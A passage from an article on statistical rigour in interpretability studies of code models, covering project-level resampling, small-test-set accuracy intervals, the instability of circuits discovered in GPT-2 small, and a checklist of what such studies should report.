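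        sample += pairs_from[project]
    results.append(total_change(sample) / total_gap(sample))
```

Resampling whole projects and taking the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the effect. If this interval is much wider than the one from resampling individual pairs, the effect depends on the project. With only 17 projects, even the wider interval is rough, so it also helps to recompute the effect with each project left out in turn. Generated pairs should be grouped by the real bug or exercise they came from, and each group resampled as a unit. If a pair came from two of these, their groups should be merged.

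Accuracy measured on a small test set is imprecise. Melo and colleagues randomly split each dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Their best result comes from a set of 90 bugs, which leaves about 36 methods for testing. If a classifier gets 32 of 36 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 75% to 96%, even if one treats the methods as independent.

None of these intervals corrects for a systematic flaw. In the example with 10,000 pairs, resampling would confirm the narrow interval around 1.4.

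### How much a circuit depends on the examples

Circuits need their own measure of uncertainty, because a small change in scores can move a connection into or out of the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this instability to variation between individual inputs. They computed the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small on simple language tasks, and the effect of a connection often varied between inputs by about half its average size. When they estimated the effects with gradients instead, the variation often exceeded the average.

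They then resampled the examples 100 times for each of three models and three tasks, and looked for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would have about 72 in common. Switching to a new dataset of the same type gave an average of 0.790, and paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.799. The paraphrasing average leaves out one task, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two.

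Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and suggest a tentative minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Method choices also need checking. For one task and model, combining scores by their median instead of their sum and using a different replacement activation produced a circuit whose overlap with the reference circuit was only 0.086.

An average circuit can also hide several different ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. The other study found high stability under paraphrasing, but it compared circuits averaged over many prompts. Such an average can stay much the same even if it describes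 no individual prompt well.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers every way of expressing a task. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small models and simple grammar, but the warning also applies to code. A missing null check and a wrong operator may involve different parts of a model, as two sentence templates do. Researchers should therefore compare circuits within and between kinds of repair before averaging them.

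The same study offers a more stable way to score connections, which reduces variation between samples but not differences between templates. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the examples. This guarantee would be useful, but it would cover only stability. For example, if nearly every fix in the dataset adds a check, a method could find the same circuit for added checks every time.

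### What to report about the pairs

A study that draws causal conclusions from code pairs should report:

- the source of the pairs, the number that each filter removed, and the kinds of repair that remain
- the share of labels that a test or sanitizer confirmed on both versions, and the error rate in a hand-checked sample of the rest
- the share of fixed versions that are longer, equal in length and shorter, and the share of pairs whose tokens line up in the model under study
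- the share of pairs with incidental edits, and the effect of those edits in a sample with all four versions
- the accuracy of the length rule and a word-frequency classifier on the same pairs
- the project and original bug behind each pair, the rule for splitting the data, and the dates of the bug and the fix relative to the model's training cutoff
- the number of pairs that the researchers dropped because the model responded alike to both versions
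- the numbers of pairs, bugs and projects, with intervals from resampling both pairs and projects, and the overlap between circuits from different samples and kinds of repair
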